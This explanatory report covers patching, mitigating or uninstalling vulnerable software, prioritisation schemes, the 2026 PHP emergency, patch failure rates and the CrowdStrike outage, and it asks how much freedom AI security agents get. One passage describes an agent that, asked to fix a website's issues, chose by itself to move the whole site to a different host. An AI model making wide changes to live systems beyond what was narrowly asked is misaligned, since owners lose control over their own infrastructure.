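# Patching or uninstalling vulnerable software, and when an AI security agent should act without human approval

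## What can be done about a vulnerable program, and what does an AI security agent add?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that fixes a vulnerability, usually delivered as an update from the maker. Any organisation with more than a handful of computers is likely to have known vulnerabilities on some of them, and somebody has to find them and decide what to do. Some organisations now give part of that work to a security agent, an AI system that chooses security actions and carries them out through tools, with limited step-by-step direction.

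The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, a voluntary international effort, authorises software makers, researchers and others to give each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so that scanners and administrators can refer to the same flaw without confusion. The US National Vulnerability Database reported over 40,000 new CVEs in 2025, according to *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a flaw should get an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so a CVE entry does not mean there is an update to install. Products that share the same vulnerable code also share one identifier, so updating one program on a laptop can leave the same flaw in others. A well-documented setting that an authorised user has changed from its default should not get an identifier, so an administrator who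 opens a database to the whole internet may create a vulnerability that no CVE entry describes.

Remediation means removing a vulnerability from a system, by patching or uninstalling the software. Mitigation means making the vulnerability harder to exploit while it remains, for example by disabling a feature or isolating the machine. Official documents define these terms slightly differently. In its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, counts a system as remediated once a patch or configuration change has left it no longer vulnerable, and as mitigated when other controls only reduce the risk. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) use "mitigate" for both, including patching, in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST. The narrower sense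 of "mitigate", which excludes patching, is more useful here because a mitigated machine is exposed again as soon as someone lifts the mitigation.

An invented company, Larkfield, makes the choices easier to follow. It has three problems:

- Its 400 laptops carry an outdated file-archiving tool with a known vulnerability. Thirty people opened the tool in the last 90 days. A payroll script that runs every night on one of the laptops also calls it.
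- Its public web server has a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.
- Its internal payroll database has a known flaw too, and the supplier supports only one version, the flawed one. If Larkfield installs any other, it loses support.

### The options

Souppaya and Scarfone point out that installing a patch or moving to a newer version is the only response that can completely eliminate a vulnerability without removing functionality. Often, though, it can't be done immediately. The maker may not have finished the patch, or may no longer support the product. The organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage or update other software first. In heavily regulated fields, such as safety-critical equipment, the manufacturer may insist on testing and certifying every update, and a customer who installs one before then can void the warranty. Larkfield's database is a mild example of this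 problem.

Once a vulnerable program is uninstalled, attackers can no longer exploit it and it never needs another patch. Uninstalling also stops whatever the program was doing, which at Larkfield includes a task on the payroll laptop that no employee ever sees on screen.

Disabling or isolating a program leaves it in place but blocks access to the flaw. When a patch does not exist or has not been tested, CISA tells agencies to disable the affected service, block access to it at the firewall, or monitor it more closely. However, blocking public access to a web server stops customers as well as attackers. Shirudo, an open-source Linux tool that OpenAI and Cisco launched in November 2026, aims to be more precise. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026), an AI agent picks up a newly disclosed vulnerability, reproduces the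 exploit, and writes a small "shield" against it. The shield runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, through eBPF, a Linux facility that accepts small confined programs without a restart. The operator can see what the shield would have blocked before approving it. Each target machine checks the shield's cryptographic signature before loading it, and the shield is removed when the real patch arrives. Two of its developers, Borkmann and Fastabend (2026), write in *shirudo* that they built it because data centres and embedded devices have long patch-and-reboot cycles, and fixes increasingly have to land sooner than those cycles allow. Such a shield would suit Larkfield's web server, if it works as its developers describe.

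An organisation can also do nothing and accept the risk. Every organisation does this by default, usually without noticing, because any program may contain flaws that nobody has found. Accepting a known flaw can be reasonable if existing defences make it hard to exploit or the possible damage is small. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) asks for a formal written record of every such exception. The record at least shows that the organisation chose to accept the risk and did not overlook it.

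Souppaya and Scarfone also list transferring the risk as an option, either by buying insurance or by subscribing to the software as an online service that the provider patches. Insurance pays for some of the damage but doesn't fix the flaw.

### From inventory to verification

Choosing among these options is one step in a cycle that starts with an inventory of what the organisation owns. The inventory has to list the software and versions on every machine, including the libraries inside programs, because programs that use the same library can share its flaws. For each machine, Souppaya and Scarfone would also record who administers it, which people and services use it, what already protects it, how much the organisation depends on it, when it may restart, and whether a contract restricts patching. They concede that a complete inventory may be unattainable and recommend a nearly complete one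 that automated tools update constantly. In their view, monthly or quarterly scans, once normal practice, are no longer enough. At Larkfield, an administrator would see from the contract field that patching the database is restricted. The field for connected services would show that the payroll script uses the archiving tool, which a count of people opening the tool would miss.

Detection matches the inventory against lists of new vulnerabilities. It needs accurate version numbers, which generally requires scanning with a login on the machine, because a scan from outside underreports. It also has to establish whether an attacker has already got in. CISA sorts systems at this point into not affected, susceptible and compromised, and compromised systems go straight to incident response. Larkfield's web server could be compromised, in which case a patch would close the hole but leave in place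 any back door an intruder had already installed.

Prioritising is necessary because the findings outnumber the people. The common starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. Arifin and colleagues cut 3,983 scanner findings down to 82 with a pipeline that drops everything below 7.0. That is a large saving, but a bare threshold also drops a flaw rated 6.5 that attackers are using today. Czarniak offers a sample formula that takes in more of the circumstances, with each part on a scale of 0 to 100:

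Score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × asset + 0.4 × threat

Severity is the CVSS score times ten. The asset figure runs from 25 for an internal machine without sensitive data to 100 for an internet-facing one that holds customer data. The threat figure runs from 25 for a theoretical and difficult exploit, through 75 for one with a published working demonstration, to 100 for a flaw that relevant attackers are exploiting. Suppose Larkfield's internet-facing web server holds customer data and has a flaw rated 7.5 that relevant attackers are exploiting. Its score is 15 + 40 + 40, or 95. If the archiving tool has a flaw rated 9.8, with a published demonstration, on laptops that hold nothing sensitive, its score is 19.6 + 10 + 30, or about 60. The web server's flaw therefore comes first, despite its lower severity. Czarniak acknowledges that the weights are subjective. The score also depends on setting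 the asset figure well, and a laptop that runs payroll surely deserves more than 25.

The US government took a similar approach in June, when CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities fast and let them defer the rest. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions that determine how soon a flaw must be fixed: whether the public can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog (the government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used in real attacks), whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether a successful exploit gives the attacker partial or total control. Taking the machine off the internet can therefore change the deadline.

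The choice of action then depends on the remedy as well as the flaw: whether a patch exists, whether it needs a restart, what else relies on the program, and what the supplier will allow. Souppaya and Scarfone think it is hopeless to work this out afresh for each new vulnerability. They recommend that organisations group similar machines in advance and write a plan for each group, covering routine patching, emergency patching, emergency mitigation and machines that cannot take patches. Larkfield's laptops would fall under the routine plan and its web server under one of the emergency plans. The database would count as unpatchable for now, so the remaining option is to isolate it, for example with a firewall rule that lets only the payroll application reach it.

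Execution begins with getting the patch from a genuine source and checking that nobody has tampered with it. A person or an automated tool then tests, schedules, distributes and installs the patch, and often has to restart the program or the whole machine. This step requires knowing which earlier updates the patch depends on and when an outage is tolerable, and having a way to undo the installation if it goes wrong. A patch can also change existing security settings without anyone noticing, and so create a new vulnerability while fixing another.

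Verification has to establish both that the change is present and that it has taken effect. A server may have the new files on its disk but still be running the old program from memory because nobody restarted it. Someone should also confirm that the service still works. Later checks matter too, because a user can uninstall a patch and a restored backup can bring the flawed version back. Marking a fix as done is a poor substitute for these checks. Microsoft's *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent*, the manual for an AI feature of the device-management service Intune, describes a "Mark as applied" option that an administrator can select after following a suggestion. Selecting it records only the administrator's word and the time.

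### Three jobs that go by the name of AI patching

People use "AI patching" to mean writing a fix in a program's source code, installing the software maker's update on a machine, or changing settings or removing software. These actions carry quite different risks.

Whoever maintains the source code has to write the fix. Czarniak would let an AI system propose the change but not put it into the product. Automated tests check for regressions, which are things that used to work and now fail. The original exploit is run again to show that the flaw is gone, and an engineer reviews the result before accepting it. This all happens before any customer's computer changes. Larkfield could not fix its payroll database this way because the supplier has the code. Each fix a supplier publishes becomes an update that someone else must install.

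Installing an update puts the maker's code on a live system, meaning a computer in real use. The maker has presumably tested the patch, but not with everything else on that machine. Changing settings or removing software lacks even that assurance, because the resulting combination of software and settings may exist nowhere else. Shirudo's shields, whose code an AI system writes, also change a live system, because they immediately alter how the running machine behaves.

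A request to fix security problems can easily lead an agent from one job into another. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman describes asking ChatGPT Work, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, to assess his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, and he asked it to fix them. Over the next hour, it used his browser to operate the control panel of Cloudflare, the service that received visitors' requests and forwarded them to the Amazon servers hosting the site. It changed the settings for the site's address records and encryption, and began phasing in a protection against forged email. It also removed an insecure version of jQuery, a common code library, and moved the whole site from Amazon's servers to Cloudflare's. Brockman was pleased with the outcome, but he has an interest in the product, and an agent's mistakes matter less on a simple site with a single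 owner than on most systems. His request allowed the agent to update jQuery, remove it or change the host, and the agent decided which of these to do.

### A script and an agent

Automatic updating is much older than AI agents, and Souppaya and Scarfone think organisations can't keep up with patching without automation. An ordinary update service or script follows fixed rules, such as "if the installed version is older than a given number, install the new one and restart at 3 a.m." An administrator can read the rule beforehand, test it on a spare machine, and predict fairly well what it will do on hundreds of laptops.

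Its weakness is that the author has to foresee the circumstances. Suppose Larkfield has a rule that uninstalls any vulnerable program if people have opened it on fewer than a tenth of the laptops in the last 90 days. Thirty people use the archiving tool, each on one laptop, which is 7.5 percent of the laptops. The rule therefore removes the tool everywhere, and the payroll script that depends on it fails that night.

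A security agent told to deal with the archiving tool might check the scheduled tasks on each laptop, find and read the script, and leave that one machine alone. It might instead update the tool there and remove it elsewhere. It might also never check, or find the script and rewrite it badly. All of these are possible because the agent chooses its own actions. Nobody can review its commands in advance, as they could with a prewritten script, because the agent writes them as it works and may write different ones on a second run.

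Products with "agent" in the name vary widely in how much of this freedom they have. An administrator has to start each run of Microsoft's Vulnerability Remediation Agent by hand, and the agent only produces a list of suggestions. Its advice to expedite a Windows update follows a fixed rule, a CVSS score of 9.0 or more. In Arifin and colleagues' system, fixed rules check whether a finding is relevant and rank it, a trained model estimates missing severity ratings, and a large language model mostly interprets untidy text and drafts the advice. A person must still approve any action that is destructive or affects a live system.

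Czarniak would allow somewhat more, at least for containing an attack. AI could help sort alerts faster and recommend a response, but execution would stay within "well-defined, pre-tested workflows". Brockman says OpenAI sets bounds on automated responses at work and leaves the highest-impact decisions to people. He gave the agent far more freedom on his own website. Under Czarniak's rule, an agent at Larkfield could start a rehearsed procedure to isolate the web server. It could not improvise a workaround for the payroll script, so the laptop with that script would have to wait for a person.

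## How quickly does a vulnerability have to be fixed?

How quickly a vulnerability has to be fixed depends mostly on how soon attackers start using it, which for popular software can be within days. WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, released a fix for a serious flaw on Friday 17 July 2026. By Sunday the research company VulnCheck had verified more than two dozen different demonstration exploits, and by Monday it had confirmed real attacks on its decoy servers, according to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week*. A site whose owner waited until Monday to update may already have been attacked.

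Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. An automatically generated briefing from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) puts the average "time to exploit" for high-profile flaws at minus seven days, but this is weaker evidence of attacks before a patch than it looks. A negative number would normally mean that attacks began before the patch came out. The briefing instead takes it to mean that they began before most companies had finished patching, and one of its examples is a flaw that attackers began exploiting within days after disclosure. A few extreme cases can also greatly lower the average. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days, although nine of the ten owners had five days to act.

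Organisations usually take weeks to fix a vulnerability. The most widely quoted figures come from Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, whose 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that these organisations had fully remediated only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median presumably covers only vulnerabilities that were eventually fixed, since a median of 43 days across all of them would mean that at least half had been fixed. If so, it makes organisations look faster than they are.

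Much of the data comes from Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanning. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says Qualys contributed an analysis of more than a billion anonymised remediation records across four of the annual reports. The sample is very large, but it probably covers only organisations that at least pay for a scanner. CyberScoop reports that Verizon attributes the decline to volume, because the median organisation had more KEV vulnerabilities to patch than before. Help Net Security notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug hunting by attackers, so that doesn't explain the decline.

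### Scoring urgency

An organisation that can't fix everything in time needs a way to choose what to fix first. The CVSS severity score is the oldest of the three common methods. An analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or some action by a user, and how badly it would damage the secrecy, correctness and availability of data. A formula combines these into a score. The standard has optional parts for current threats and local circumstances, but the published score usually omits them, so it doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the machine is used for.

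Analysts also disagree about severity. The security vendor Penligent found that the US National Vulnerability Database listed two scores for one of the July WordPress flaws, 9.8 from the organisation that issued the identifier and 7.5 from CISA. An agent with Microsoft's threshold of 9.0 would treat this flaw as urgent or routine depending on which score it read.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the estimates daily. They cover attacks anywhere in the world, so they don't depend on whether Larkfield's copy is reachable or how much damage an attack there would do. Many low scores can also combine into a high overall probability. If Larkfield had 200 findings at 1 percent each, and the chances were independent, the probability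 that attackers would exploit at least one of them somewhere within 30 days would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that produces an action or a deadline instead of a score. The analyst answers a few questions, each with a small set of allowed answers, and an organisation can choose questions that suit its work. CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes a typical set of answers for a flaw that lets an attacker crash one kind of PHP server: no known exploitation, automatable, partial impact. Anyone can check and dispute those answers, which is harder to do with a score such as 7.5. But the results can be coarse. A tree that asks only whether a flaw is in the KEV catalog treats a flaw with a published working exploit the same as one that nobody has managed to exploit.

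### CISA's deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (June 2026), a directive that is compulsory for civilian federal agencies, uses an SSVC decision tree. CISA justifies the directive partly by the prospect that attackers' use of AI will shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the vulnerability it fixes. Agencies must start meeting the directive's deadlines on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that certifies cloud services. There is no record yet of whether they can meet them.

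The tree's four yes-or-no questions concern exposure, KEV listing, automation and impact. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE, and each agency has to answer the first for its own machines. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines three of the terms more exactly:

- The machine is publicly exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network such as the internet.
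- The exploit is automatable if attackers can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and triggering the flaw.
- The impact is total if the attacker gains full control of the vulnerable software or can read everything on the system. Otherwise it is partial.

CERT/CC also lists the deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers, rearranged here:

| | Not automatable, partial impact | Not automatable, total impact | Automatable, partial impact | Automatable, total impact |
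|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

The three-day limit applies whenever at least three of the four answers point to higher risk. CISA's Chris Butera described it the same way to reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Some accounts, including the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), mention three days only for flaws that meet all four criteria, which makes the rule look narrower than it is. A KEV listing always brings the limit down to 14 days or less, but if total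 impact is the only answer that points to higher risk, the fix can wait for the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already broken in. Inside Privacy summarises the order of work in CISA's guidance. Within two hours of a KEV listing, staff should work out whether the case needs triage. Between two and 24 hours, they save evidence, starting with whatever is in the machine's memory, and then install the patch. They contain the affected systems, analyse the evidence on the second day and report by the end of the third. Restarting a computer erases its memory, so an agent that patched and restarted a server within a minute would meet the deadline but could destroy evidence of a break-in.

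Larkfield is a private company, so the directive doesn't bind it, although CISA encourages everyone to follow it. Suppose the flaw in Larkfield's public web server is in the KEV catalog, and attackers can automate the exploit and take full control. Under the directive, Larkfield would have three days to fix it, plus the triage. Disconnecting the server from the internet would be sensible but wouldn't extend the deadline, because the other three answers would stay the same. If attackers couldn't automate the exploit, disconnecting the server would extend the deadline from three days to 14.

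By contrast, Larkfield could leave the archiving tool's flaw until the next major upgrade, despite its severity score of 9.8. This assumes that an attack would give total control but that attackers can't automate it, because they can't scan for laptops that have the tool. The laptops also aren't publicly exposed, and the flaw isn't in the KEV catalog. Waiting that long seems lax when a working exploit is in circulation. The directive relies on CISA to notice when real attacks begin, at which point the limit drops to 14 days.

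Suppose the payroll database has a flaw that attackers could automatically exploit to gain total control, but nobody has exploited it yet. Larkfield has 60 days to fix it. If the flaw then enters the KEV catalog, the deadline becomes three days, with triage, even though the supplier still supports only the flawed version. Isolating the database with a firewall rule wouldn't change the deadline, since the database was never publicly exposed. Wiley's lawyers point out that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers are using before CISA lists them. An agency that has severe difficulty installing a patch is supposed to contact CISA. FedRAMP is more flexible with cloud providers. They don't need to fully fix a flaw if they mitigate it until attackers can no longer automate the exploit or reach the flaw from the internet, but they must assume that every exploit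 is automatable unless they have evidence against it.

CISA expects the urgent class to be small. At one large agency it analysed, 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day class and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. AFCEA applies the same figures to federal agencies in general, but CyberScoop's narrower version is safer because one agency's findings may not resemble another's. Even at 1 percent, an agency with 100,000 open findings would have 1,000 to fix in three days.

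Butera says agencies can meet the three-day deadline, and that CISA decided against a 24-hour one for that reason. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. Wiley's lawyers call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The three days include weekends, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site iThome. Verizon's median of 43 days supports the doubters, although it comes from organisations that weren't free to postpone 60 percent of their other patches. The first months after 7 December should begin to show whether postponing patches saves enough time.

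### Updating by default

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts less weight on sorting and more on installing updates routinely. On 1 May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He argues that software makers have neglected security for years, and that skilled people with AI tools can now find and exploit the resulting flaws in bulk. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" across all types of software.

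The following month's releases offer some support for this. Microsoft's June release fixed 204 vulnerabilities, and its Edge browser received fixes for another 360 in Chromium, the open-source browser it is built on. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday*, calls this busier than usual and sees the effect of AI tools in the browser figure. One busy month doesn't establish a trend. The count also overstates the patching work, because a single browser update can deliver all 360 fixes, and six of Microsoft's own vulnerabilities were in cloud systems and required no action from customers.

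Whitehouse recommends an "update by default" policy. In practice, this includes automatic updates, even on embedded devices, and hot patching, which changes a running program without a restart, according to SQ Magazine. Organisations can make exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

Under CISA's table, a low-risk update can wait until the next upgrade, while the British policy is to install it unless there is a reason to hold it back. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because CISA is rationing staff time and automatic updates use very little of it. Larkfield could let its 400 laptops update automatically and reserve its administrators' time for the web server and the database, but a faulty update would then also be installed on every laptop. The payroll database would also need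 an exception, even though nobody's safety depends on it, because Larkfield would lose the supplier's support if the database updated automatically.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of nearly 70 percent of websites, including those built with WordPress. In October 2026 its maintainers had to fix two flaws that could let an attacker take full control of a server. Every PHP version of the past decade had at least one of them, according to the cloud security company Wiz (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). Wiz was one of several organisations that shared credit for the discovery. OpenAI says it helped researchers find the vulnerability (Combs, 2026, *PHP vulnerability*).

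*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws came on 17 October, before any public fix. Researchers and maintainers had been keeping the flaws confidential until a patch was ready, but the information leaked, according to Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026). On 20 October, PHP's maintainers published an urgent notice telling users to prepare to upgrade, but no patch was available yet.

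On 21 October at 03:02 UTC, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on rules to block the attacks. The maintainers released the patches the same day. Rather than risk a break-in, website owners had by then taken hundreds of sites offline, as Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the major sites affected.

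Even with patches available, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An up-to-date inventory and a routine check after each update would have answered most of these questions. The project no longer issues updates for PHP 8.1 or older, so owners of sites on those versions had to move to a newer version, find a fix elsewhere or rely on filters.

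Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr told Greig on 21 October that attackers were also using AI to write a variety of tools. None of the attacks he had seen had succeeded yet, but he didn't expect that to last. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the patches came out. This is common because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

By 26 October, the PHP maintainers had announced a third flaw, which they left for a routine release rather than an emergency one because it depends on "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

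CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday 29 October to deal with the first two flaws, eight days after the patches and 12 days after the first known attempt. It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the June table had already been in force, a public PHP server would probably have had a three-day limit even without a KEV listing, because it was exposed and the attack was apparently automatable and gave full control. A shorter deadline would not have helped between 17 and 21 October, before the patches came out, when the only protection was to filter the traffic or take the site down.

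## How often do patches break systems, and how is the damage limited?

Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time, but it also gives the owner less time to check the patch for side effects. Some patches break other parts of the system. Others fix only part of the vulnerability, so the owner believes a machine is safe when it isn't.

### How a patch that looks correct causes harm

A patch can work on its maker's test machines but fail on other computers because of software already installed there. In December 2026 Microsoft confirmed that some Windows 11 computers could no longer start. According to KBY Technologies' *PxHlpa64.sys Windows 11 Boot Loop* (2026), the cause was an old driver left behind by disc-burning software. The driver conflicts with a Windows feature called virtualization-based security, and the computer restarts repeatedly, hangs at the logo or enters recovery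 mode. The fault began with an optional preview update, listed in Microsoft's *October 28, 2026* (2026), about five weeks before the company confirmed the cause.

Patches also change default settings. Suppose an update to Larkfield's web server turns off an outdated encryption method. Customers notice nothing, because their browsers use a newer one, but a courier company's old system can no longer connect to collect the day's orders.

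A forced restart interrupts whatever the machine was doing. It can also expose an older problem, such as a setting someone changed months ago that prevents the server from starting. If the server hasn't restarted since then, nobody finds out until a patch requires it to.

When a patch fails to install, the machine may keep working normally but stay vulnerable. The Russian games site PlayGround.ru reports in *Microsoft подтвердила сбои установки ноябрьского обновления Windows 11* that Microsoft confirmed such failures with its updates of 10 November 2026.

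An incomplete fix is harder to notice because the installation succeeds. On 8 July 2025 Microsoft patched SharePoint, its document-sharing server, but attackers found a way around the fix. According to PatchDayAlert's *The patch that wasn't*, organisations that installed the patch the next day were still open to attack, and Microsoft issued emergency updates later that month.

### Measured failure rates

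The usual starting point is a study of open-source software. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected fixes for 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects and searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same CVE or the original fix. Setting aside fixes that developers had merely split into several parts on the same day, they found further changes for 440 CVEs, or 14.2 percent. They then examined a random 50 of these by hand. In 26 cases a fix had been incomplete, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems, and 11 had only harmless follow-ups such as added documentation. Scaled up to all the CVEs, this gives:

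Incomplete: 26/50 × 14.2% ≈ 7%

Regressive: 17/50 × 14.2% ≈ 5%

About 11 percent of the vulnerabilities had a regressive fix, an incomplete one, or both. With a sample of only fifty cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 3 to 7 percent for regressive fixes and 5 to 9 percent for incomplete ones. The search also missed any correction whose author didn't mention the earlier fix, which makes the estimates too low. But developers may have corrected some defective fixes before releasing them, so the rate among released patches could be lower.

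The median time to a correction was 33 days for regressive fixes and about six months for incomplete ones, probably because users complain when something stops working but have no reason to notice a vulnerability that is only partly fixed.

In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) used an automated search for follow-ups to 8,100 patches and found that 476, or 5.9 percent, needed a supplementary patch. In 84.6 percent of those cases, the public vulnerability reports didn't mention the supplementary patch. An administrator or security agent relying on those reports would install only the first patch and treat the vulnerability as fixed.

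The newest figures, for the Linux kernel, come from *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026), a paper that AI models largely wrote and analysed under Beale's direction. It reports 0.060 follow-up fixes per CVE fix within 180 days and 0.089 within two years, but doesn't separate incomplete fixes from ones that caused regressions. It also cites a finding by the company Terra Security that 3.2 percent of the kernel's CVEs came from fixes for other CVEs. Stricter review evidently doesn't prevent all incomplete fixes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the causes of 26 such fixes, all of which had gone through a review process that is stricter for security bugs than for others.

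Size is a useful warning sign. For kernel fixes of all kinds, Beale fits this formula to the expected number of follow-ups within two years, where *s* is the number of lines changed:

N(s) ≈ 0.004 + 0.013 × s^0.7

A typical fix of seven lines averages about 0.055 follow-ups, and one of 100 lines about 0.33. These rates barely changed between 2018 and 2023. In 2026 the number of fixes to older kernel code tripled, and the share with a recorded test fell from 12 to 7 percent. Even so, follow-ups to CVE fixes within 90 days fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per fix. Beale leaves open whether the new fixes are better or whether developers are too busy with old code to find the mistakes in new fixes. If developers are too busy, the missing follow-ups should appear during 2027.

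A much higher figure comes from Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers. He told Hurley (2022) that 10 to 20 percent of its purchases resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. That is a share of the bugs people chose to sell, not of all patches, and recent patches are a convenient place to look for bugs.

Neither these studies nor news reports about Windows give the share of machines that a given patch will break, which is the number an administrator most needs. TechSpot's *Microsoft confirms latest Windows 11 update is crashing games and rebooting PCs* (2026) reports that the August 2026 update did both. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft rolls out emergency update for Windows 11's latest patch* reports that September's update caused crashes on computers with AMD graphics and made the file manager hang, and that Microsoft followed it with an emergency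 update. With the October and November faults, that makes four months in a row in which an update caused trouble on some computers, though each fault may have affected only a tiny fraction of Windows machines.

An update with more fixes is also more likely to break something. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched over 1,000 flaws in Windows* said readers might want to wait before installing the update. If 5 percent of 1,000 fixes each introduced a new error, the update would contain 50 new errors. Microsoft tests its updates before release, so the real number may be much lower, but even a low error rate per fix can produce a faulty update almost every month.

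### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). The outage disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare, and led to lawsuits.

The update contained new data rather than new code, so it was not a patch in the usual sense. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer to monitor for signs of attack. New versions of the sensor contain new code. Between versions, the company sends out "Rapid Response Content", which is data that specifies what behaviour the sensor should look for, so that it can respond to a new attack technique without changing the code.

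CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a feature the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every detection rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for a value there.

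One of the two rules that CrowdStrike released on 19 July did require a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and read memory past the end of the list. Such an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but the sensor's driver runs in the kernel, where the same error crashes the whole computer.

Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests were 12 fixed cases, all with the wildcard in the last field. A separate program checked each new rule before release, but it was written as if the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike was also confident because four earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines in March and April. Those rules had the wildcard too, so their success was no evidence that a rule without it would work.

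The update reached so many machines because it bypassed the precautions CrowdStrike applied to new sensor versions. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), those versions went first to its staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The update was Rapid Response Content, which had no such stages. It went out at 04:09 UTC to Windows machines that were online and had sensor version 7.11 or later, and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. A customer who had chosen to keep an older sensor could still have lost every machine if that sensor was version 7.11 or later.

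Withdrawing the update didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. The driver loads early during startup, so these computers crashed again before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in safe mode, which loads only essential drivers, then delete the faulty file and restart. Computers with encrypted disks often each needed a separate recovery key as well. CrowdStrike says about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

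The company corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every new rule, including with real values in every field. It releases new rules to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, pausing after each to watch for trouble. Customers can decide when and where to accept them. The staged release matters most because it also limits the damage from mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

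Other organisations can make the same mistake if they have a careful process for software but don't apply it to settings and data. Shirudo's kernel shields need a staged release as much as patches do.

### Updates that an attacker has tampered with

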